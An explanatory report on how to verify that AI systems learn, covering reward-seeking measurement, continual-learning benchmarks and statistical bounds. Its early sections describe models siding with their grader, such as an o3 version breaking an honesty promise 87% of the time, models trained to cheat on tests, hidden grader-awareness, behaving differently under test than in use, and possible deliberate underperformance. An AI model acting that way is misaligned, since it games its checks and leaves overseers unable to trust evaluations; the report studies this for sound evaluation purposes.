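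Engineers can instead sample the set by training with many seeds. McCoy's experiment did this with 100 copies and showed that the standard test did not establish whether a copy would handle swapped subjects and objects well. Even if all 100 had handled them well, another good solution might still have failed, and a different training procedure might have found it. Verification is harder still for a system that learns in use, because new data changes L and therefore the set of good rules.

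### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and producing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second strategy reward-seeking and point out that the two strategies look identical whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

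By Bayes' rule, if a model that pursues the intended goal and a model that gives whatever answers the grader rewards are equally likely to pass a test, passing it does not change the odds between them. Passing more tests of the same kind does not change the odds either. McCoy could expose the word-overlap shortcut by writing sentences on which it fails, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will also get those sentences right, because the grader rewards the right answer.

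Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. For a behaviour f, the measure is

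Δ<sub>f</sub> = logit R(grader wants f, developer does not) − logit R(developer wants f, grader does not),

where R is how often the model does f, and logit R, the logarithm of R/(1 − R), keeps the measure comparable between common and rare behaviours. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

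They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader over other parties also rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied by evaluation.

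As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. It grew from 16 points to 78, which is hard to explain without a real change in how much the grader's wishes mattered.

Højmark and colleagues also measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating versions. But reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ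 in training and in many other ways, so nobody can yet say what caused the different results.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers one explanation for why training would favour such a strategy. A pattern of reasoning spreads during training if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and it has a head start if it was likely to begin with. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model in which an AI can improve in each training environment either by getting better at the task directly or by reasoning about the grader. Skill at the task may be useful in only one environment, while reasoning about the grader can help in all of them. If reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as direct skill does, adding more varied environments makes training more likely to favour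 it.

The toy model relies on assumptions that its author calls unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve a model's ability to do it by reasoning about the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further by introducing a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and testing it on language models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

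Training on more varied tasks favours any method that works across all of them. In the regression experiment, this moved the model from memorising tasks to a method that works on new ones, which is what the owner of a learning detector wants. But paying attention to the grader also works across all graded tasks. A developer who varies the training to produce a better learner may instead get a model that is better at pleasing the grader, and won't be able to tell which from scores on graded tasks.

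### One behaviour under test, another in use

Shadab and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2021, which they called "differential learning". A learner that can tell test inputs from real ones might develop one rule, P<sub>T</sub>, for tests and another, P, for real use. Even a careful tester would then measure only P<sub>T</sub> and learn nothing about P. They compare this to a student who learns how to do well on the exam without learning the subject.

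Reusing the same tests makes a system more likely to pass them without behaving well elsewhere, because the learner gets repeated chances to adapt to them. Engineers who release frequent updates often reuse tests this way. An attacker could also tamper with a system so that it detects tests and behaves well only during them.

Their evidence was thin at the time. They cited experiments in which neural networks misread images with changes too small for people to see. Those experiments prove that a network can react to differences a tester would miss, but not that it distinguishes tests from real work. A system wouldn't need cunning to do that, however. If engineers always test a detector with the same twelve films and tell it after each one whether it was right, it may simply learn those twelve films.

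Language models now provide much more direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

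The o3 versions had higher figures on tests designed to bring out such reasoning. They wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. So in some transcripts the model aimed its final action at the grader without writing about the grader, and a tester who read only its reasoning would have missed those cases.

These percentages show that testers can no longer assume a model treats a test like any other input, but they don't measure how often a model behaves worse in use than under test. Awareness of a grader in 5% of episodes could leave behaviour unchanged in all of them, or could matter a great deal in the few where doing the task well differs from appearing to do it well. The ability to recognise a test could also allow a model to underperform deliberately, which would undermine a bound claim.

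A model that suspects it is being tested can spoil a test for reward-seeking. In a transcript Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, GPT-5.5 was told that the grader would reward something other than what the user wanted. It treated the conflict as a test and gave the answer the user wanted, so it looked like a model that puts users first. This is one reason they taught models about the grader through fine-tuning instead of stating its preferences in the prompt.

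Training against bad behaviour faces a similar problem. A model may learn in which settings graders penalise the behaviour and avoid it only there. Højmark and colleagues cite what they call preliminary support from earlier experiments, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

One response is to monitor the system in use instead of testing it beforehand. For the detector, that could mean comparing its alarms in June with what guards found on their rounds. This gives evidence about P itself, provided the system has no information that distinguishes the work people will check from the work they won't. If it does, it may follow a different rule on the unchecked work, and the checks will not reveal it.

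## Measuring learning separately from prior skill

A system that does a task well may have learned it during the test or had the skill from the start. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, complained that AI researchers mostly compared systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games, without asking where the skill came from. With enough training data or built-in knowledge of the task, developers can make a system as skilled at it as they like. A tester then learns very little from the score about how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

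A high score is better evidence of an ability to learn when it comes from a person than from a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other skills in the same way. A chess program may play just as well because its programmers did the learning. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

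Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. This efficiency depends on what the system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differed from anything it had met before. If two detectors become equally accurate in a new car park, the more intelligent one needed less footage and less built-in knowledge of car parks.

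Not everyone accepts this definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that acquiring skills efficiently covers everything people mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is a sign of intelligence. The building's owner can ignore the dispute and look for a detector that learns, whether or not that counts as intelligence. Chollet also accepts that a plain skill score is the right measure when people only want the system to do the specified task.

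Recent benchmarks measure something simpler than Chollet's efficiency. They give every system the same amount of experience and measure how much it improves.

### What a test of learning needs

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set three conditions that a series of tasks must meet before better scores count as learning, and they add a control run. A test of learning therefore needs:

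- Hidden structure that the tasks share and that the training data does not contain, such as the layout of an unfamiliar database. The system has to discover it from experience.
- Feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, that makes earlier tasks informative about later ones.
- Room to improve, so that every system starts well below the highest possible score.
- A control run without memory, in which the same system does the same tasks but cannot use what it learned on earlier ones.

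A series of tasks from an ordinary benchmark cannot measure learning separately from prior skill. Benchmark designers usually pick varied, independent tasks, so solving one helps little with the next.

The control run matters because scores can rise for other reasons. If a detector makes fewer mistakes in June than in March, it may have learned something, or the nights may just be shorter. Asawa and colleagues therefore compare a stateful run, in which the system keeps what it learned on earlier tasks, with a stateless run, in which it starts each task afresh. If r<sub>t</sub> is the score on task t, the gain on that task is

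g<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub>(stateful) − r<sub>t</sub>(stateless).

An easy task raises both scores, so its easiness cancels out.

Some tests that look similar lack this control. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 series of five professional assignments, in which an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Letting agents try again with feedback after a failure, instead of submitting only once, raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. But an agent that forgot everything between assignments could also benefit from a second attempt, so this figure does not measure how much agents learned from earlier assignments.

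### Snapshots and the control run

For a stateless run, the tester must undo what the system has learned, which they can do with a snapshot, a saved copy of the learner's full state. Suppose the owner opens the car park on 1 March and the tester saves a snapshot of the detector that morning. One copy of the detector works through the month's footage and keeps everything it learns. The tester restores another copy to the snapshot before each night's footage. Both copies see the same nights, so apart from chance, any difference in their accuracy comes from what the first copy has learned since 1 March.

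The choice of snapshot determines which learning the gain includes. Restoring the detector to its state on 1 March measures what it learned in the car park, while restoring it to its factory state would also count what it had learned in the corridors.

If an agent's weights stay frozen, the tester can usually get the same result by emptying its store of notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from two narrower interventions, blocking writes to the store and blocking reads from it. Together they help show whether an agent that fails to learn is recording the wrong things or not using what it recorded.

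Snapshots also keep a system from learning from the test itself. In one experiment from the same paper, a memory system called Mem0 answered the same 50 questions at several points during a series of training dialogues. Mem0 kept writing to its memory while it answered, so its score differed slightly from the score of the version without memory even before the first training dialogue. Restoring a snapshot before each question would have prevented this.

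In the experiment, Mem0's gain averaged over all the runs was 3.2 percentage points after 64 dialogues, but −10.4 points after 128 and −11.6 points after 256. At both later points, the system would have done better with no memory. A tester who measured gain only after 64 dialogues would have approved a learner that was about to get worse, so one early measurement is not enough.

### Six domains and a changing database

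Continual Learning Bench (June 2026) covers six domains. Two or three experts reviewed each domain to check that the work was realistic and that someone who remembered earlier work could improve at it.

| Domain | Tasks in the series | What a system can discover | What it is scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels transmitters use, including those silent at the moment | Overlap between reported and true channels |
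| Software engineering | 19 bug fixes | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | Steps saved, if the fix works |
| Disease forecasting | 20 reports on a fictional disease | What predicts survival across five studies, each with a biased sample | Improvement on a crude forecast |
| Database querying | 40 questions | How the database names and stores things | Queries saved, if the answer is right |
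| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of prices in three shops | Accuracy of the forecast |

The database task uses real Amazon product reviews. Asawa and colleagues hid the structure by replacing the column names with obscure abbreviations and making the database's conventions inconsistent. For example, prices are stored in cents for electronics and in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

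Suppose a question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that has already found the right table and knows that the "vrf" column marks verified purchases needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent without memory has to use two or three queries to find this out again.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so an agent that relies on its notes will get a plausible but wrong answer. A table of musical instruments' attributes also gets a new name and loses some rows. To do well on the second half, the agent has to notice which parts of what it learned no longer apply and keep using the rest.

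### Normalised gain

Systems start from different levels, so Asawa and colleagues divide each system's gain by the room it had to improve:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless).

Suppose the maximum score is 1. A system that scores 0.70 without memory and 0.72 with it has a normalised gain of 0.02/0.30, or 6.7%. A system that scores 0.30 without memory and 0.50 with it has a normalised gain of 0.20/0.70, or 28.6%. The first system is still much better at the task, but the second learned more from its experience. Education researchers have used the same kind of measure to compare students' progress in physics courses.

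On the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 per question with memory and 0.205 without, a normalised gain of about 44%.

Across all six domains, the highest average was much lower, at 25.4%. It came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory system, just its whole history kept in context. Asawa and colleagues concluded that this approach outperforms systems built to manage memory, and some of their comparisons strongly support this. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, plain context gained 20.1%. A notepad that the model maintained gained only 7.8%, and ACE, which keeps an updated playbook, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost.

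That conclusion is too broad, though. Mem0 with GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%, level with plain context. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained more than plain context (9.4% against 6.2%), although the margins of error overlap. Keeping everything in context also becomes harder as experience accumulates, because context length is limited. These series had at most 120 tasks, and a detector in an office building would produce far more history.

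Memory sometimes made systems worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds (the game's standard bet) per hand of poker when it treated each hand separately, but only about 1.0 when it kept a notepad. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated future demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales for five years. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It was reacting to each result instead of building up a view of the long-run trend.

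Asawa and colleagues also separate gain on the first task after a change, such as a new poker opponent, from gain on the tasks that follow. Gain on the first task shows whether earlier knowledge carries over to new conditions, while later gain mostly reflects how quickly the system adapts to them. GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no gain on the first task. It learned within each stretch of similar tasks, but that learning helped little when conditions changed. This is a serious weakness for a detector that must cope with new kinds of intruder, and it can't be seen from the overall gain.

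### How far to trust a gain

Gain depends on the baseline as much as on the learning, so a low baseline can make a poor system look like a good learner. In the disease-forecasting task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems because it did so badly without memory. Even with the notepad, it had the lowest score, worse than the crude forecast that gives every group of patients the study's average survival.

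The baseline can differ even between systems that use the same model. ACE and Mem0 both ran GPT-5.4 on the bug fixes. With memory, ACE scored 11.6 out of 19 and Mem0 scored 11.1. Yet Mem0's gain was nearly twice as large, because it scored only 8.1 without memory, while ACE scored 10.0. A developer could therefore inflate the gain by making the system worse when its memory is empty, so testers should always report the stateful score alongside the gain, as Asawa and colleagues do.

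Some of these differences may also be due to chance. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory (except OpenAI's agent Codex, which was too expensive), but only once without, because the order of tasks cannot matter to a system that forgets each one. But language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a second run without memory would have given a somewhat different baseline. The published margins of error for gain on each task are the same as those for the score, so they don't include this uncertainty.

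Dividing a system's gain by its room to improve corrects for a low start, but it magnifies chance differences when the starting score is near the maximum. If a system scores 0.98 out of 1 without memory, a chance difference of 0.01 changes its normalised gain by 50 percentage points. This is another reason to use a test that leaves plenty of room to improve.

A positive gain also doesn't show what caused it. An agent with memory usually has more text to read and may spend more computation on each task, and either could help. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends further controls, including a version given the full history as plain text, one that can search a fixed store of documents, and one given the same amount of computation. If a memory system beats the version with the full history, it is probably organising its experience usefully.

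### Games with invented rules

One way to ensure that a system starts without the relevant knowledge is to invent the world it has to learn about. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with rules that are new or contrary to common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. The player sees a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to infer the rules from what happens.

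Agents play most games five times in a row, and the five hardest games ten times. Ten of the games are fixed, with the same situation each time. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change between rounds but the rules stay the same. In *Poisoner*, for example, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes never change, but the menu does. In three of its first five rounds, one agent running GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had rejected dishes in that position before. An agent running Kimi K3 compared the dishes he had accepted and worked out that sourness made no difference to him, a fact it could use with any menu.

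Li and colleagues measure improvement as the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few. This compares late rounds with early ones, whereas gain as defined above compares runs with and without memory. They also included a control in which the agent forgets everything between rounds. In that control, Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points on a scale that mostly runs to 100, and Claude Opus 5 got worse by 5.1. When the same models could read the full record of earlier rounds, they improved by 16.9 and 11.4 points respectively. The control also gives a rough idea of the noise. Claude Opus 5's score changed by about five points when no learning was possible, so an improvement of that size is weak evidence of learning.

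In the main comparison, eleven models ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context, carries out its actions and stores its notes. The table shows some of their results, along with those for Claude Code and human players.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
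| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 without memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Among the models in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, so ranking models by skill does not rank them by learning. However, Qwen improved by only 2.2 points more than Opus 5.5, and it had more room to improve. If scores rose steadily, Opus 5.5 began at about 50 and Qwen at about 39, which means Opus 5.5 closed roughly 46% of its gap to 100 and Qwen 41%. By this rough estimate, Opus 5.5 was the better learner.

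The harness made a bigger difference than the choice between these models. Claude Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points in OpenCode and by 27.1 points in Claude Code, a larger gain than any model made in OpenCode. Any conclusion about learning therefore applies to a model together with its harness, and an engineer who replaces either one has to measure again.

Comparing agents with the "best human" favours the humans, because that score is the highest among the 21 to 30 students who played each game, while each agent's best score is an average over three attempts. The average student scored below nearly all the agents. But the students could not use code, and some agents solved one game by writing programs to infer its rules. There is also no human run without memory to compare with, because a student cannot be restored to a snapshot.

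The students' behaviour may be more informative than their scores. In the fixed games, Li and colleagues compared the three best human players with agents running Claude Opus 5. The agents repeated more of their previous actions from one round to the next. After a round that went worse than the one before, the humans set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time and the agents 22%. In a game about making gems, one agent tried a single combination of valuable gems and failed. Before the last round, it wrote itself an instruction never to try any others. It then scored 83 out of a possible 791, the same as in each of the two previous rounds. An agent like this has drawn a false conclusion from its experience, and the instruction it saved keeps it from correcting the mistake.

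Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned the rules or only the particular situation. They took the ten games that change between rounds and made versions in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round when the situation stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when it changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively. Testing only on unchanging games would have made Sonnet 5 look like the faster learner. For the detector, this means testing with new intruders and different lighting each night.

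### Knowledge from before the test

Invented rules stay unknown only until somebody publishes them. Suppose a tester asks models to invent a training method as good as one people recently developed. A model trained before the method was published has to work it out. A newer model may do better only because it has read about the method, so its result can't show how much it could have invented itself.

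Continual Learning Bench may have a similar weakness. Its bug fixes come from two public code repositories, tablib and tenacity, which may well be in a model's training data. The model would then already have some knowledge of the structure it is supposed to discover, such as which file holds the main code. The paper also describes the database's quirks and how it changes after question 20, so a future model trained on the paper will start with some of the answers.

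The control run gives some protection against mistaking prior knowledge for learning. A model that already knows the database does well with or without memory, so its gain will be small. But the control run can't rule out delayed recall. Suppose a model has read about the database but doesn't recognise it from a single question. After a few questions, it recognises the abbreviations and recalls the rest. Its score rises only in the stateful run, so the recall looks like learning. Testers can reduce this risk by generating new hidden structure for each test and keeping it private.

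Answers can also leak from the learning tasks into the test tasks. An agent that fixes a series of bugs in one program might improve by copying its earlier fixes. To prevent this, *EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) requires test tasks to need the same capabilities as the learning tasks but different solutions. In one learning task, for instance, a program has to recover from a crash without losing its queued jobs. A test task needs the same kind of recovery in a different business system that shares no code with the first.

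The benchmark has 30 learning tasks and 13 test tasks. Software turns the records of the learning tasks into a bank of written skills, which the testers freeze so that the agent cannot learn from the test. In the published experiment, GPT-5.5 did four of the test tasks, three times each, with 20 skills and with none. It passed 51.3% of the checks with the skills and 46.6% without them. The skills had a much larger effect on speed, reducing average coding time from 189 minutes to 84.

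Tan and colleagues then deleted about 70% of the learning records, built a new bank of 20 skills from what was left, and got the highest pass rate, 52.6%. They take this to mean that the quality of the skills matters more than the amount of experience behind them. But differences of a few points could also be noise, since each condition had only twelve runs. The time saved is better evidence that the skills helped. The saving remained after they deleted most of the records, but disappeared when they removed the core engineering skills from the bank and left only three basic ones.

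### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet proposed his own test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. Its latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to a test of learning. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, agents must adapt to new interactive environments as they go. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that agents aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by acting.

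AI systems have improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3 since its launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in September, using a standard harness that lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a different setup called a Provider Adapter, the news site EconoTimes reported in October. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal. The winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

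These scores are good evidence for a presence claim. An agent that completes environments without being told the rules must have learned a good deal about them while playing, provided it had not seen them or similar ones before. But the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best learners in a setup where they score 100%. One model's scores also differed by 37 points between two setups, which again shows how much the harness affects scores.

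An ARC-AGI-3 score also doesn't measure a gain. To measure one, a tester would have to let the agent play a series of related environments and compare it with a copy that is reset to its original state before each environment. The comparison would separate what the agent figures out within one environment from what it carries over to the next. The detector's owner wants it to do both, because a detector that worked out each new threat from scratch would be slow every time.

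### Learning that changes the weights

Almost all of this evidence concerns systems whose weights stay fixed and whose learning is stored as text. Asawa and colleagues tested no methods that update weights, though their benchmark allows them. Li and colleagues excluded such methods, and the agents in *Continual Learning Exam* and EngramBench also learned without changing their weights. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore no evidence about a detector that retrains its neural network every night.

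In principle the tester can measure gain for that detector in the same way, with a snapshot that includes the weights, but also has to check for side effects. Adding a note to a store leaves the other notes unchanged, but changing the weights can affect everything the network does. Training on footage from the car park might make the detector better there and worse in the corridors. Testers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they would miss them if they measured gain only in the car park.

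*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore recommends testing old skills again after each update. Let R<sub>t,i</sub> be the score on skill i after update t. If the system learns skill i in update i, then R<sub>i,i</sub> shows how well it learned that skill at the time, and R<sub>t,i</sub> for t greater than i shows how much of the skill it retained. Suppose the detector scores 0.90 in the corridors after its first update. After a second update, on the car park, it scores 0.80 in the car park and 0.60 in the corridors. Then R<sub>1,1</sub> = 0.90, R<sub>2,2</sub> = 0.80 and R<sub>2,1</sub> = 0.60, so the owner can see that the corridor score fell by 0.30 after the car park update.

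Stored notes can also cause losses, as Mem0's falling scores showed, so the same table is useful for agents with frozen weights. Its main drawback is its size, since after 100 updates that each add a skill, it has 5,050 entries on or below the diagonal. The tester should run each test on a restored snapshot so that the detector does not learn from the test.

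## What results on tested tasks say about untested ones

Shadab and colleagues could not say how many tests would justify confidence in a learning capability. Statistical methods can give a number if the source of the tasks is known. Suppose a security company wants to sell its learning detector to car parks. It picks 200 at random from a list of all its likely customers, installs a copy of the detector in each, and scores each copy after a month of learning. It can then use the scores to estimate how well the detector would learn in the car parks it did not pick.

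### Baxter's model

Baxter (2000) made this idea precise in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. In his model, a task is a source of examples, each an input with its correct output. One car park is one task, and its examples are video clips, each paired with the right response. A task environment is a probability distribution over tasks, and the model assumes that every task the learner will meet comes from it. The no-free-lunch theorems show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A sample consists of n tasks drawn from the environment and m examples drawn from each task.

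Baxter's learner uses the sample to choose a hypothesis class, which it keeps for later tasks. In character recognition, for example, each task might be to tell one character from all the others. A step that undoes small rotations of the image helps with every character, including those the learner was not trained on. Baxter cites an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

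A learner can go wrong in this model because it has seen too few tasks or too few examples of each. If all its car parks were multi-storey, it may have learned how to learn in multi-storey car parks only, and more footage from the same buildings will not correct that. If it has only a few clips from each car park, it cannot tell what works even in those car parks. Baxter proved that with enough tasks and enough examples per task, the average error on the sample will probably be close to the average error over the whole environment.

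For an error within 0.1 and 95% confidence, his theorem requires about 130,000 tasks with at least 6,400 examples each, even if the learner has only one class to choose from. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

Baxter also showed that learning related tasks together can reduce the number of examples each task needs. For a neural network that uses the same features for all n of its tasks, the number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, where a reflects how many examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b reflects how complex the possible features are. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, then, up to a constant factor, a single task needs 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks need 200 each.

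More recent work separates the same two errors. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) bounds the error of transformers that learn from examples in their context. Once training has covered enough tasks, the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −1/3, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples. In *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026), increasing the number of training tasks from five to 100 cut the estimation error by about 90%. This was measured on one kind of problem, and the paper's theory does not bound how fast the error must fall as training tasks are added.

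### How many tasks to test

A tester who has one finished learner to assess needs far fewer tasks than Baxter's theorem requires. Let the scores on n independent tasks lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≥ observed average − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the detector averages 0.80 over 200 car parks, the margin is 0.087, so the company can claim a true average of at least 0.71. To reduce the margin to 0.01, the company would need about 15,000 car parks.

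Now suppose the 200 results come from 40 nights in each of five car parks. Nights in the same car park share its lighting, layout and cameras, so they are not independent samples of the environment. The tester then has five independent scores, one per car park, and the guaranteed average falls to 0.25.

That figure is not too pessimistic, even if the detector scored about 0.80 in all five car parks. Suppose it fails completely in 45% of all car parks and scores 0.80 in the rest, so its true average is 0.44. There is still about a 5% chance that five random car parks would all be ones where it works. No method that is valid for every environment could therefore guarantee an average much above 0.44 from five scores of 0.80.

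Testing on more nights in the same car parks would hardly improve the estimate. Suppose the detector's success rate averages 0.80 and varies between car parks with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 40 nights in each of five car parks, the standard error of the average is 0.093. With 4,000 nights in each, it only falls to 0.089. With one night in each of 200 car parks, the total is the same 200 nights as in the first case, but the standard error is 0.028.

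Showing that failures are rare requires a different calculation. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when n is large. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

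| Independent tasks | Guaranteed average if the observed average is 0.80 | Highest plausible failure rate if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

If each trial takes a month of learning, running 30,000 trials one after another would take 2,500 years. Copies of the detector can work in parallel, but each needs a different car park.

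Estimating gain, the score with memory minus the score without it, takes even more tasks, because gain can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which doubles the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for 200 car parks is 0.17, so an average gain of 0.15 would not be enough to show that the detector learns anything. A method that accounts for how much the gains vary could give a smaller margin if they are all similar. Benchmarks have far fewer than 200 tasks. Continual Learning Bench has six domains, which count as six tasks if the claim is about domains in general, and they are not a random sample.

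The 95% applies to the testing procedure. If testers repeated it many times with new random car parks, the guaranteed average would exceed the true average at most 5% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues write such guarantees as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

### When the tasks also shaped the learner

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply in this form if the company adjusted the detector until it did well in the 200 car parks. The detector may then suit those car parks better than others. Testing it in new car parks solves the problem, but these may be scarce. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let the company use the same car parks to adjust the detector and to calculate the guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker the more the detector changed in response to them.

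These bounds describe a learner by a probability distribution over rules. It begins a task with a distribution called a prior and ends with one called a posterior. Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, extended the method to future tasks by letting the learner improve its prior from one task to the next. A detector might begin by favouring rules about human shapes and, after many car parks, favour rules about moving shadows. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, derived a tighter version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

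er(Π) ≤ êr(Π) + (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> √( [D(Π‖Π<sub>0</sub>) + E D(Q<sub>i</sub>‖P) + ln(2nm<sub>i</sub>/δ)] / [2(m<sub>i</sub> − 1)] ) + √( [D(Π‖Π<sub>0</sub>) + ln(2n/δ)] / [2(n − 1)] ).

- n is the number of observed tasks, and m<sub>i</sub> is the number of examples in task i.
- P is a prior, and Q<sub>i</sub> is the posterior that the learner reaches on task i when it starts from P.
- Π<sub>0</sub> is a distribution over priors, fixed before the learner sees any task. Π is the distribution over priors after it has seen all n.
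- E means the average over priors P drawn from Π.
- D(A‖B) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(A/B) under A. It is zero when A and B are the same and grows as they move apart.
- êr(Π) is the average error on the examples from the observed tasks, and er(Π) is the expected error on a new task from the same environment, after the learner has trained on that task's examples. Errors lie between 0 and 1.

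The sum over i is the penalty for having few examples per task, and it vanishes as every m<sub>i</sub> grows. The last square root is the penalty for having few tasks, and it vanishes only as n grows. Pentina and Lampert explain that a learner with unlimited data from a few tasks is still uncertain about the environment, while one with little data from each of unlimited tasks is still uncertain about the individual tasks.

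With 200 tasks and 95% confidence, the penalty for having few tasks is 0.15 even when D(Π‖Π<sub>0</sub>) is zero, meaning the tasks did not change the learner's prior. If the divergence is 100, the penalty is 0.52. When the divergence exceeds about 390, the penalty is greater than 1 and the bound no longer excludes anything. The divergence easily becomes this large in a neural network, because every weight can add to it.

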